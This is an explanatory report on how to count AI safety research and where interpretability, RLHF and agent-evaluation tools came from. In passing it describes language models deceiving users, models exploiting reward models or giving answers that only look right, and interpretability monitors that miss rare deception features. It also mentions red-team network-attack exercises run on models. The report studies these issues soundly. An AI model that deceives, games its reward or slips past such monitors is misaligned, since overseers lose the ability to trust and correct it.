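*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looks at the three companies with the most convenient lists of publications. It covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic.

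The result for Anthropic surprised the author, who suggested that the company might be doing as much safety research as before while publishing more about its products. A title is also weak evidence, and 59 posts over ten years are few for fitting a trend. The main weakness, as the author points out, is that every item counts the same. A post on the front page of a company's website differs from a paper in an index, so the levels can't be compared between companies. The author thought only DeepMind's share came close to the share of researchers' time that goes to safety.

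The conference data show some of what these companies contribute. Google DeepMind staff are authors on 107 of the safety papers counted in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Many of those papers had lead authors from other institutions, with company staff as mentors or co-authors.

A count of publications can't include work that a company keeps to itself. Some of this work never becomes a paper, such as testing a new model before release or finding out why a training run produced a model that deceives its users. A company may also withhold a result because it would help competitors or show attackers how to get around a safeguard. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* mentions acquaintances at DeepMind who seem to find it harder to get resources for safety work or permission to publish it. This evidence is second-hand, but if it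 is right, a fall in a company's safety publications could mean only that the company had tightened its publishing rules.

A headcount could include people whose work is unpublished, but McAleese relied on public websites, which don't show how engineers at AI companies divide their time. He estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 85 technical safety FTEs between them. If that is far too low, the paper counts wouldn't help detect the error, because they leave out unpublished work.

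Leaving out unpublished work understates effort by more than it understates what the field as a whole has learned. Suppose two companies each spend ten person-years developing the same safeguard and neither publishes it. A count of published work misses twenty person-years of effort, but one company could have developed the safeguard in ten, and researchers elsewhere can't build on the result.

### Why the totals differ

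The table sets out the five main counts.

| Count | Unit | Where it looks | What counts as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | FTEs | 68 technical organisations | Working at a listed organisation | 620 in 2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Accepted papers | Three conferences | Misalignment and frontier risks | 2,328 since 2019 |
| ETO | Articles | AI research in English | Almost any work on making AI reliable or fair | About 45,000 for 2018–2023 |
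| LessWrong history | Preprints | arXiv | Use of safety phrases | 3,813 in 2025 |
| *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* | Blog posts and papers | Three companies' websites | A model's reading of the title | Trends in safety's share only |

Broadening the definition of safety roughly triples the number of safety papers in Silva's collection. Under the narrow definition, there are 2,182, or 3.1% of the collection. The same procedure found 4,226 papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Most of these would also count as safety papers under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, raising the share to about 9%.

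The definition of safety also affects the trend. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched for keywords in papers from the three machine learning conferences and the main language-processing ones. It counted hate speech, harmful content and false information as safety topics, and found about 600 safety papers (9%) in 2022 and over 2,000 (12%) in 2025. The narrow definition, applied to the three machine learning conferences alone, gives 1.0% and 6.1% for the same years. Safety therefore grew modestly from an already fair-sized share of research on the wide definition, but went from almost nothing to a substantial share on the narrow one.

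The narrow definition counts only papers about highly capable systems, so part of the narrow field's growth comes from a wider shift in what machine learning researchers study. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that generative AI, which includes the language models behind chatbots, rose from about 15% of papers in 2022 to about half in 2025. If safety had kept a constant share of generative-AI research, its share of all papers would have roughly tripled. Its share actually grew sixfold. A researcher who switches from studying attacks on image classifiers to studying attacks on chatbots moves from the reliability class to the safety class, perhaps while using much the same methods. Counting this as new effort is reasonable if the new work helps with advanced AI, but the earlier work may have helped too, and the narrow count leaves it out.

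The choice of venues changes the number of safety papers much more than their share of all papers. Under the narrow definition, three conferences had 744 safety papers in 2025 and ten had 1,282, but the share was just over 6% in both cases. A few well-chosen conferences are therefore enough to estimate the share. Estimating the total requires much wider coverage, including preprints, reports and blog posts, without counting the same paper twice. The same research can appear as a preprint, a conference paper and an article in ETO's database, so the totals in the table can't be added together.

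Differences in units are harder to deal with. The three-factor formula needs people or money, but most of the counts that reach outside the safety organisations are of papers. Converting papers into either requires an estimate of how much work goes into a paper, and none of the five counts provides one. If the average safety preprint takes half a person-year, the 3,813 from 2025 represent about 1,900 FTEs. If it takes two person-years, they represent about 7,600. A paper with eight authors might have taken anywhere from half a person-year to two, because some of them may have spent a year on it and others an afternoon.

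The conversion would also have to count a paper that changed how people work as the same amount of effort as one that nobody used. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* reports the impression that most of the papers in its database were not substantive, and that many academics write to build a reputation. If that is right, a correct count of person-years would still overstate what outside researchers have added to the effort stock, unless their work receives a lower weight.

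## Where interpretability tools came from

One way to tell influential papers from unused ones is to trace a tool back to the ideas behind it, although this covers only one tool at a time. Interpretability is a good place to start because it is the largest topic among safety papers at the main conferences and matters to many plans for safe AI. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* noted in 2020 that 6 of the 11 alignment proposals in a recent overview relied on some way of seeing what a model has learned.

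### How to trace a tool

An evaluator can pick a tool that safety researchers use now, list the ideas it could not have worked without, and record who produced each one and why. For each idea, the evaluator can then estimate how much later the tool would have arrived without it.

How much credit an idea gets depends on how long safety research would have been delayed without it. Suppose a university department spent thirty person-years on a statistical method, and a safety team could have worked out a good enough version in one. Borrowing the method saved the team one person-year. An idea's age also matters. If a 1996 paper had never been written, somebody else would probably have published its idea long before a safety team needed it in 2023. A single old paper may therefore deserve little credit, even if the literature it belongs to saved safety researchers years.

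One common mistake in tracing a tool's origins is to give equal credit to every earlier idea it builds on. A 2023 paper on the tool examined below cites a 1975 paper for the function that turns negative numbers into zeros. If we gave that function as much credit as the decision to look inside language models, we would have to count most of computer science as AI safety research.

The other mistake is to trace only tools that succeeded. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech listed nine useful academic contributions, including inverse reinforcement learning (working out what someone wants from what they do). He said these were only notable things he had come across. Shlegeris pointed out that the nine came from two decades of academic work, while Leech had named two results from safety researchers in a single year that seemed more important. A list of successes also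 doesn't show how much other research led nowhere. Tracing disappointing tools as well helps with this, and so does checking what came of a random sample of mainstream papers.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, one from each neuron. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes the model harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

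The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, write it as two equations:

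c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Here x is the list of activations, and each row of the matrix M is one feature. The first equation gives c, the strength of each feature, with the ReLU function setting any negative strength to zero. The second adds the active features back together to get x̂, the reconstruction. Training adjusts M and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

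The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by a constant, α. This penalty favors explanations that use few features. Suppose the activations have length 1 and point halfway between two perpendicular directions. A dictionary that contains the halfway direction can reconstruct them with one feature at strength 1, for a penalty of α. A dictionary with only the two perpendicular directions needs both at strength 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41α. Raising α leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

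Researchers then have to work out what each feature means. Cunningham's team gave a language model samples of text that activated a feature and asked it for a description. The model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. Of the first five features in one layer, one for the letter W scored 0.55 and one for legal terms scored 0.19. Another, described as representing actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11, so its description failed to predict its activity.

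### The mathematics came from outside

The idea of a sparse code comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field had a computer learn to represent photographs of natural scenes with only a few active elements at a time. The elements it learned looked like small edges at different angles, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Olshausen and Field wanted to explain how animals see, but their work became one of the foundations of dictionary learning, which searches for a set of building blocks and reconstructs each piece of data from only a few of them.

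Safety researchers acknowledge that their methods build on earlier work. Cunningham and colleagues call their problem equivalent to sparse dictionary learning and cite Olshausen and Field. Bricken and colleagues say that their decomposition is not new. They also rely on compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a shorter one. This is normally impossible but can work if most of the numbers in the long list are zero.

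Autoencoders also rely on the assumption that neural networks represent concepts as directions. Much of the early evidence for this came from research on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Researchers found in 2013 that adding and subtracting these lists could capture relationships between words.

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes in 2016 to understand what the middle layers of a network do. A researcher trains a simple classifier on the activations from one layer, for example to tell singular nouns from plural ones. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form. According to *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field by Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), academic language researchers were using similar probes the same year to look for grammar inside their models. Probes require researchers to choose a concept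 in advance, whereas sparse autoencoders produce a dictionary without that choice.

### What safety researchers added

In March 2020 Chris Olah and others at OpenAI began a series of articles on circuits, which are small groups of connected neurons that together do a recognisable job. Most interpretability research on images at the time tried to show which pixels had influenced a model's answer. Olah's group wanted to know how the network computed the answer, and he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to mark the difference. Some of the group later moved to Anthropic and turned to language models, where their discoveries included the induction head, a mechanism that continues a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", it finds the "B" that followed an earlier "A" and predicts "B" again.

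Neurons with several meanings made circuits hard to read. Anthropic's researchers studied superposition in small artificial networks in 2022 and at first hoped to train models that didn't have it. Bricken and colleagues explain that they gave up because training can favour neurons with several meanings even without superposition. In their example, four equally common features each call for a different next word, and one neuron can only be on or off. If the neuron fires for the first feature alone, the model predicts the right word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

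That left dictionary learning, for which Anthropic's researchers tried several classic algorithms but chose a simpler autoencoder, partly because it could handle 8 billion samples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself had no way of using. They trained the autoencoder on a layer of 512 neurons and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. During training they reset features that had stopped activating so that the autoencoder could reuse them.

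Cunningham's group had published similar results a few weeks earlier. Its members came from organisations including Apollo Research and the MATS training programme, and they cite the risk that AI systems might deceive people as a reason for the work. They built on an earlier report by Lee Sharkey, a member of the group, and others. Bricken and colleagues describe their own approach as similar to that report's.

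Zeyu Yun and others had tried dictionary learning on a language model before safety researchers did, in a 2021 paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Its co-authors included Olshausen and Yann LeCun, who was then at Facebook and is a prominent sceptic of catastrophic AI risk. The method attracted far more attention after the 2023 papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a flurry of follow-up work and note that academic language researchers had long been interested in sparse encoding. Safety researchers therefore contributed the scale and sustained effort more than the initial idea.

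In 2025 Anthropic combined features and circuits in a method called circuit tracing. Its researchers replaced parts of a language model with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. They could then graph how the active features influenced one another on a particular prompt. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to the answer, Austin.

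### How well the tools work

In the model's early layers, Cunningham's features were much easier to describe than individual neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods. By the fourth layer, they were about as interpretable as those from independent component analysis, one of the older methods, and in the last layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Other researchers have since trained autoencoders on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic reported that its circuit tracing graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried.

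Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to check whether an autoencoder has found them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features, recovered 43%. Yet all four reconstructed the activations equally well, explaining 71% of their variance. They mostly found the common features and missed the rare ones, which is a serious weakness for safety work because a feature for deceiving the user might be rare.

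The team then tested autoencoders on real language models. For comparison, it also trained versions in which either the feature directions or the patterns that activate them stayed random or close to random. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on how well single features matched known concepts, and slightly higher, 0.73 against 0.72, on a test of editing a model's behaviour.

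Korznikov and colleagues show that good scores on the standard tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's real features. Their results don't show that autoencoders learn nothing, because even the restricted versions could still learn a good deal. One version kept each feature direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones), which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to that starting point.

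Other work raises similar doubts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that a feature usually responds to only one concept, but that each concept is spread over many features. Turning up a single feature often changed several concepts, even in idealised conditions. Switching off a feature for deception might therefore leave some of the deception in place and damage something else. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the tests themselves by comparing 35 trained autoencoders with three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one built from known features. A good benchmark should rank the perfect autoencoder first and the damaged ones last.

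Some safety researchers had already lowered their expectations. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) report in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority. The team itself announced only that it was cutting back on sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, told Wiblin in July 2025 that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and now saw the field as one useful tool among many. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic. In April 2025 he called for more work on interpretability and thought something like an MRI scan for AI could be possible within five to ten years.

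The DeepMind result affects the count of outside contributions because linear probes came from mainstream researchers and needed little adaptation. If safety teams end up relying on probes to monitor models, mainstream research will have contributed more through this simple tool than through the mathematics behind autoencoders.

### Saliency maps and the case against large spillovers

Mainstream researchers also produced much interpretability work that has helped little with safety. Before 2020, the dominant method for image models was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. If a model labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the bird, the explanation looks convincing.

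In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depended on the model at all. They took a trained image model and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, which destroyed what the model had learned. A map that explains the model should change completely. They also trained models on images with shuffled labels, which the models could only memorise, and compared their maps with those from models trained on the correct labels.

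Simple gradient maps passed, but some popular methods failed. Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's upper layers. They compared the failures to edge detection, which can outline a bird without any training or model. They later corrected a claim that Guided Backprop ignored the model's weights entirely, since randomising the lower layers did distort its maps, but their overall findings stayed the same.

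A saliency method that gives similar pictures for a trained model and a partly random one can't show what the trained model has learned. Counting saliency papers would therefore greatly overstate how much they helped safety researchers. These papers made up a large part of the literature, so the problem goes beyond a few bad examples.

However, the people who exposed the problem were mainstream researchers too. Academic language researchers found a similar problem with probes, some of which appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and responded with better baselines and simpler probes. Korznikov's team later applied the same kind of test to autoencoders. Mainstream research has therefore also helped by showing how to catch explanations that only look right. Doubts about saliency maps were already growing when Olah began his work on circuits, and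 he wanted to distinguish his work from those maps.

### Did safety researchers repeat academic work?

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that safety researchers often reinvented methods and rediscovered findings from academic research on language models. Until mid-2023, safety researchers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, where few academics saw it. Their popular tutorials often covered the literature only from 2021 or 2022 onward. One guide credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs of a model to see what changes, although academic groups had used it on neural networks in 2020.

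Stephen Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, similarly argued in 2023 that work on superposition was less novel than it seemed, because machine learning researchers had studied much the same problem under the name "entanglement" since at least 2012. A 2016 paper on word embeddings had already used the word "superposition". Casper believed that the separate vocabulary had isolated safety researchers and other machine learning researchers from each other. He also noted that only 4 of the 21 subsections on research in an interpretability survey he had co-written drew largely on work from the safety community.

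Some safety researchers replied that two groups often study the same thing under different names, and that a fresh approach can be productive. One asked whether Casper could point to an older paper that made the same points as Anthropic's with similar experiments. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, also reports the defence that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave. Research on induction heads supports this. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that earlier work had described individual attention heads, the components that let a model look back at earlier words, while the safety researchers went further and explained how pairs of them work together.

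The charge is convincing for probing and activation patching, where academics had clearly come first. It is weaker for superposition, because academics had studied a similar problem but did not have the later results. The two groups also now work together more closely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has academic co-authors from MIT and Harvard, including Casper, and others from Apollo Research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

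If the charge is right, it weakens the case for large spillovers in the past, because an academic paper that safety researchers never read saved them no time, however relevant it was. But researchers may have read a paper they didn't cite. Casper's critique led to a discussion of causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what a network does. A commenter named a closely related line of academic research that the method's developers had apparently ignored. One of the developers replied that they had known it well, considered it importantly different and forgotten to cite it. Anyone tracing a tool's origins should therefore ask its developers what they had read instead of relying on citations alone.

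### Borrowed mathematics and targeted work

The table gives rough guesses of how much longer it would have taken to make sparse autoencoders a working tool for language models without each idea. Each guess is for the absence of the whole line of research, since someone else would probably have done the work in any single paper.

| Idea | Who developed it, and why | Likely delay without it |
|---|---|---|
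| Recovering a few active causes from a mixed signal | Neuroscientists, statisticians and engineers, to explain vision and process signals | Several years |
| Evidence that networks represent concepts as directions | Mainstream machine learning and language researchers, to understand their models | A year or two |
| Activation patching | Academic language researchers, to find out what causes a model's behaviour | A few months |
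| Superposition as an explanation for neurons with several meanings | Mostly safety-motivated researchers, to make models easier to inspect | A year or two |
| Training autoencoders on language models at scale | Safety-motivated researchers, to find features they could monitor or change | One to three years |

The delays can't be added up to divide the credit, because autoencoders needed both the mathematics and someone determined to apply it, and removing either would have delayed them. The mathematics probably saved more time than any other item in the table. But it took several fields decades to develop, while the two autoencoder papers of 2023 had 29 authors between them, so the targeted work did far more for this tool per person-year.

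The 2021 paper suggests that interpretability tools might have developed more slowly without safety researchers. Mainstream researchers had the mathematics and had applied it to a language model, but few others used the method until people with a strong reason to inspect models put more effort into it. Someone would probably have done so eventually, as language models became more important and more people wanted to understand them.

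If autoencoders do little to make advanced AI safer, neither the mathematics behind them nor the work of applying it has contributed much to safety through this tool. Even if they prove valuable, most of the mathematics was available long before 2023. It belongs in the effort stock, but it is poor evidence that mainstream papers published this year will help safety researchers as much.

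## Where training and evaluation tools came from

Safety researchers also depend on tools for training and testing models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known training method they helped to create. It has since become ordinary commercial practice, so it is hard to classify when counting safety work. Evaluations also came from both safety and mainstream researchers, but mainstream researchers had less reason to build some of them.

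### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Training makes the successful actions more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, where it isn't clear what formula could calculate the reward. A simple formula that roughly describes the goal often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

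RLHF uses people's judgements instead of a formula:

1. People compare pairs of outputs, such as two answers from a chatbot, and choose the better one.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each output a score.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original system so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model.

The steps repeat so that people also judge the system's newer outputs. Christiano and colleagues found that this improved performance and kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

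Their outputs were video clips of Atari games and simulated robots, each one or two seconds long. If the reward model gives clips A and B total scores of R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, A has an 88% chance. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the person chooses A and 2.1 if they choose B, so surprising choices change the reward model most. Because raters make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers A's chance from 88% to 84%.

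With a reward model, contractors spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task, instead of the hundreds or thousands of hours that judging all of the system's behaviour would have taken. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and it still learned most of the games and robot tasks without access to the real score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which no ready-made reward existed, from about an hour of comparisons.

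### The academic ancestors of RLHF

Academics had been training systems on human feedback for years. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learned a reward function from a human trainer, but only in much simpler settings. Leech listed it as an academic contribution in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*.

The algorithm by Christiano and colleagues had closer ancestors than TAMER. They write that it follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson and others. Bradley and Terry published the preference formula in 1952 as a way of turning paired comparisons into scores, and chess ratings work on a similar principle. For reinforcement learning, the 2017 team used two existing algorithms from capabilities research, A2C for the games and TRPO for the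 robots. Both are policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a system's behaviour to raise its expected reward.

The team's contribution was scale. Akrour's systems had four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) or were similarly small, and they relied on hand-coded features. The 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari systems had no hand-coded features. The team handled the extra complexity by using neural networks as reward models and showing people short clips instead of whole runs. Its experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's but took less than ten times as much human time.

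"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was motivated at least partly by safety. Two of its six authors were at OpenAI and three were at DeepMind, and it describes communicating our actual objectives to AI systems as a significant step towards addressing concerns about misaligned values. But other researchers were already scaling up related methods, such as learning a reward from demonstrations, so somebody would probably have done the same for human preferences within a few years, even without a safety motive.

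Tracing a successful tool back to an idea also doesn't show that the idea was useful. Leech's list includes 2014 work on active reward learning, in which the system chooses the questions that should teach it most. Christiano and colleagues used a similar approach, showing people the clips on which several reward models disagreed. This made the results worse in some tasks.

Three members of the 2017 team co-wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which presented learned rewards as a research direction for alignment. OpenAI applied the method to summarising text in 2020, in a paper whose co-authors included Christiano and Dario Amodei, and to following instructions in general in 2022. It released ChatGPT that November. Meanwhile, academics kept applying the method to robots and games. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites PEBBLE, a method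 that needs less human feedback, and B-Pref, a benchmark for comparing such methods.

Companies now use RLHF or related methods to finish training almost every commercial language model. One of these methods, direct preference optimization, came from Stanford academics in 2023 and trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI capabilities increasingly improve through techniques that developers apply after initial training, which is when they use RLHF. Whether RLHF has sped up dangerous capabilities is a separate question from who invented it.

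### What happens when a topic changes sides

A search of arXiv for RLHF, reward models and preference optimization returns 25 papers from 2021, 43 from 2022, 275 from 2023, 1,010 from 2024 and 1,777 from 2025. This seventyfold increase probably exaggerates the growth of the underlying research, because earlier papers on learning from preferences often used other terms.

Whether the 1,777 papers count as safety effort depends on the inclusion rule. Counting by topic includes all of them if alignment methods are a listed topic. Counting by aim excludes any paper that only tries to make a chatbot more pleasant or better at mathematics, and counting by employer excludes papers by anyone at an ordinary university or product team.

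It makes sense to count some of these papers, but not all. People can only reward what they notice, so a model may learn to give answers that merely look right. A paper on catching such answers could help with more capable systems, whatever its purpose, but a paper that uses a standard recipe to raise a chatbot's leaderboard score probably won't. Finding out how many papers are of each type requires reading a sample. Suppose a safety researcher reads 100 of the 1,777 papers, chosen at random, and judges that 15 help with advanced AI. The topic would then contribute about 270 papers, though with a sample this small the true figure could easily be anywhere from 140 to 390.

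The choice also changes how fast the field appears to be growing, although the underlying work is the same. The search for safety phrases described earlier found 351 papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025, an elevenfold rise. If those totals already include every RLHF paper, removing the RLHF papers leaves 326 and 2,036, a sixfold rise. If the totals include no RLHF papers, adding them gives 376 and 5,590, a fifteenfold rise.

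Switching rules partway through is worse than keeping either one throughout. Someone might reasonably count RLHF as safety research until ChatGPT made it commercial, and exclude it from 2023 onward. The phrase search found 427 papers from 2022 and 890 from 2023. If those totals include all the RLHF papers, dropping the 275 from 2023 cuts that year's growth from 108% to 44%. Safety research would appear to slow down in the same year that one of its methods spread through the industry.

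Showing each year's totals both with and without RLHF solves this problem for an annual series. The effort stock needs different treatment because it covers all the work that has helped so far. It includes the 2017 paper, even if nobody calls RLHF a safety topic any more, and later papers to the extent that they added something useful for safety. A headcount of today's safety researchers leaves out the early contributors who have moved on and the product engineers who now improve the method.

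### How METR measures what AI agents can do

Evaluation is older than AI safety. Machine learning researchers have long compared models on benchmarks, which are shared sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. People who later worked on safety also contributed to this tradition. Hendrycks and Steinhardt, for example, co-wrote MMLU, a widely used test of language models' knowledge.

The safety non-profit METR wanted a measure that would work for both very weak and very strong models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. They used 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from 1 second to 30 hours. One task is to pick out a shell script from a list of files (3 seconds), and another is to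 speed up a financial program with custom code for graphics chips (8 hours). They used more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours, to time the tasks.

They then fitted this curve to each agent's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time people take and h is the agent's time horizon. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, an agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes has an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. On the fitted curve, its chance of success is 65% on a 50-minute task and 35% on a 200-minute one.

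This curve has the same shape as the one in the preference formula, with an agent and a task in place of two clips. METR's version draws on item response theory, which exam researchers developed to estimate students' abilities and questions' difficulties from the same answers. METR replaced the estimated difficulty with the time humans take, so its results are in minutes. Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo with proposing to judge AI by human time, and they trace similar ideas to Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, who were trying to forecast transformative AI for the funder Open Philanthropy.

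METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% success rate on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

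Many of the other tools came from elsewhere. To check their result, Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a mainstream benchmark of real software problems. Horizons also grew exponentially on that benchmark, doubling about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same year. METR also has to connect each model to software that lets it use tools. The options include ReAct, which academics and Google researchers developed, and the commercial coding products Claude Code and Codex. In 2023, METR wrote its first test harness, the program that runs the tasks and records the results. By January 2026 it had moved to Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK's AI Security Institute.

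The same update expanded the suite to 228 tasks, which changed the results. METR's (2026) estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR published the old and new estimates side by side, and kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the new series so that it still reached back to 2019. Anyone who changes the definition of AI safety in a count of papers could join the old and new series in the same way.

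### What mainstream researchers did with the time horizon

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an early commentary, called METR's idea of tracking progress through time horizons novel and interesting. Mainstream researchers already had dozens of benchmarks for AI agents, many of them harder than METR's tasks, but these were usually meant for comparing models at one point in time. METR was more interested in when models would become capable of dangerous work, so it needed a scale that would stay useful as models improved.

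Others soon adopted METR's time horizon. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), on the economics of software, extrapolates METR's trend to estimate when horizons would reach a working day, week, month and year. The time horizon could therefore move from safety research into mainstream use, as RLHF did. If economists and investors become its main users, a rule that counts papers by topic will include a large business literature, and the benefits for safety will come from a small part of it.

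Mainstream researchers have also improved the time-horizon measure itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person, and replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the systems. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. Raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

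METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one to each system, and these predicted results no better than the straight line. Nguyen and Fithian's shared curve did better on tasks held back from the fitting. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but their estimates show more clearly what a particular increase means. They could do this because METR had published its data and code. Safety researchers had already defined the problem, and two outside statisticians could add something useful without first becoming experts on AI risk.

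Better statistics can't make up for missing data. Of the 31 tasks in METR's expanded suite that take eight hours or more, only 5 had human timings, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Getting better data requires writing longer tasks and paying experts to attempt them. Academics get little credit for this work, but companies that sell coding agents have a reason to do it.

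### Tests for danger and deception

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure particular abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon or breaking into computer networks, because a high score on a software benchmark doesn't show whether a model could cause a disaster. For these tests, evaluators borrowed from computer security, where companies have long hired red teams to attack their own systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, has a 32-step network attack for models to attempt. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and GPT-5.5 did so later that month.

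Security specialists already knew how to build hacking exercises for people. Safety groups and government institutes decided to run them on models before release, and tried to work out how a given result relates to risk. For example, Murray and others asked cybersecurity experts how scores on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, relate to the ability to develop malware without human help. Companies can use the answers in their safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage risks from more capable models. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

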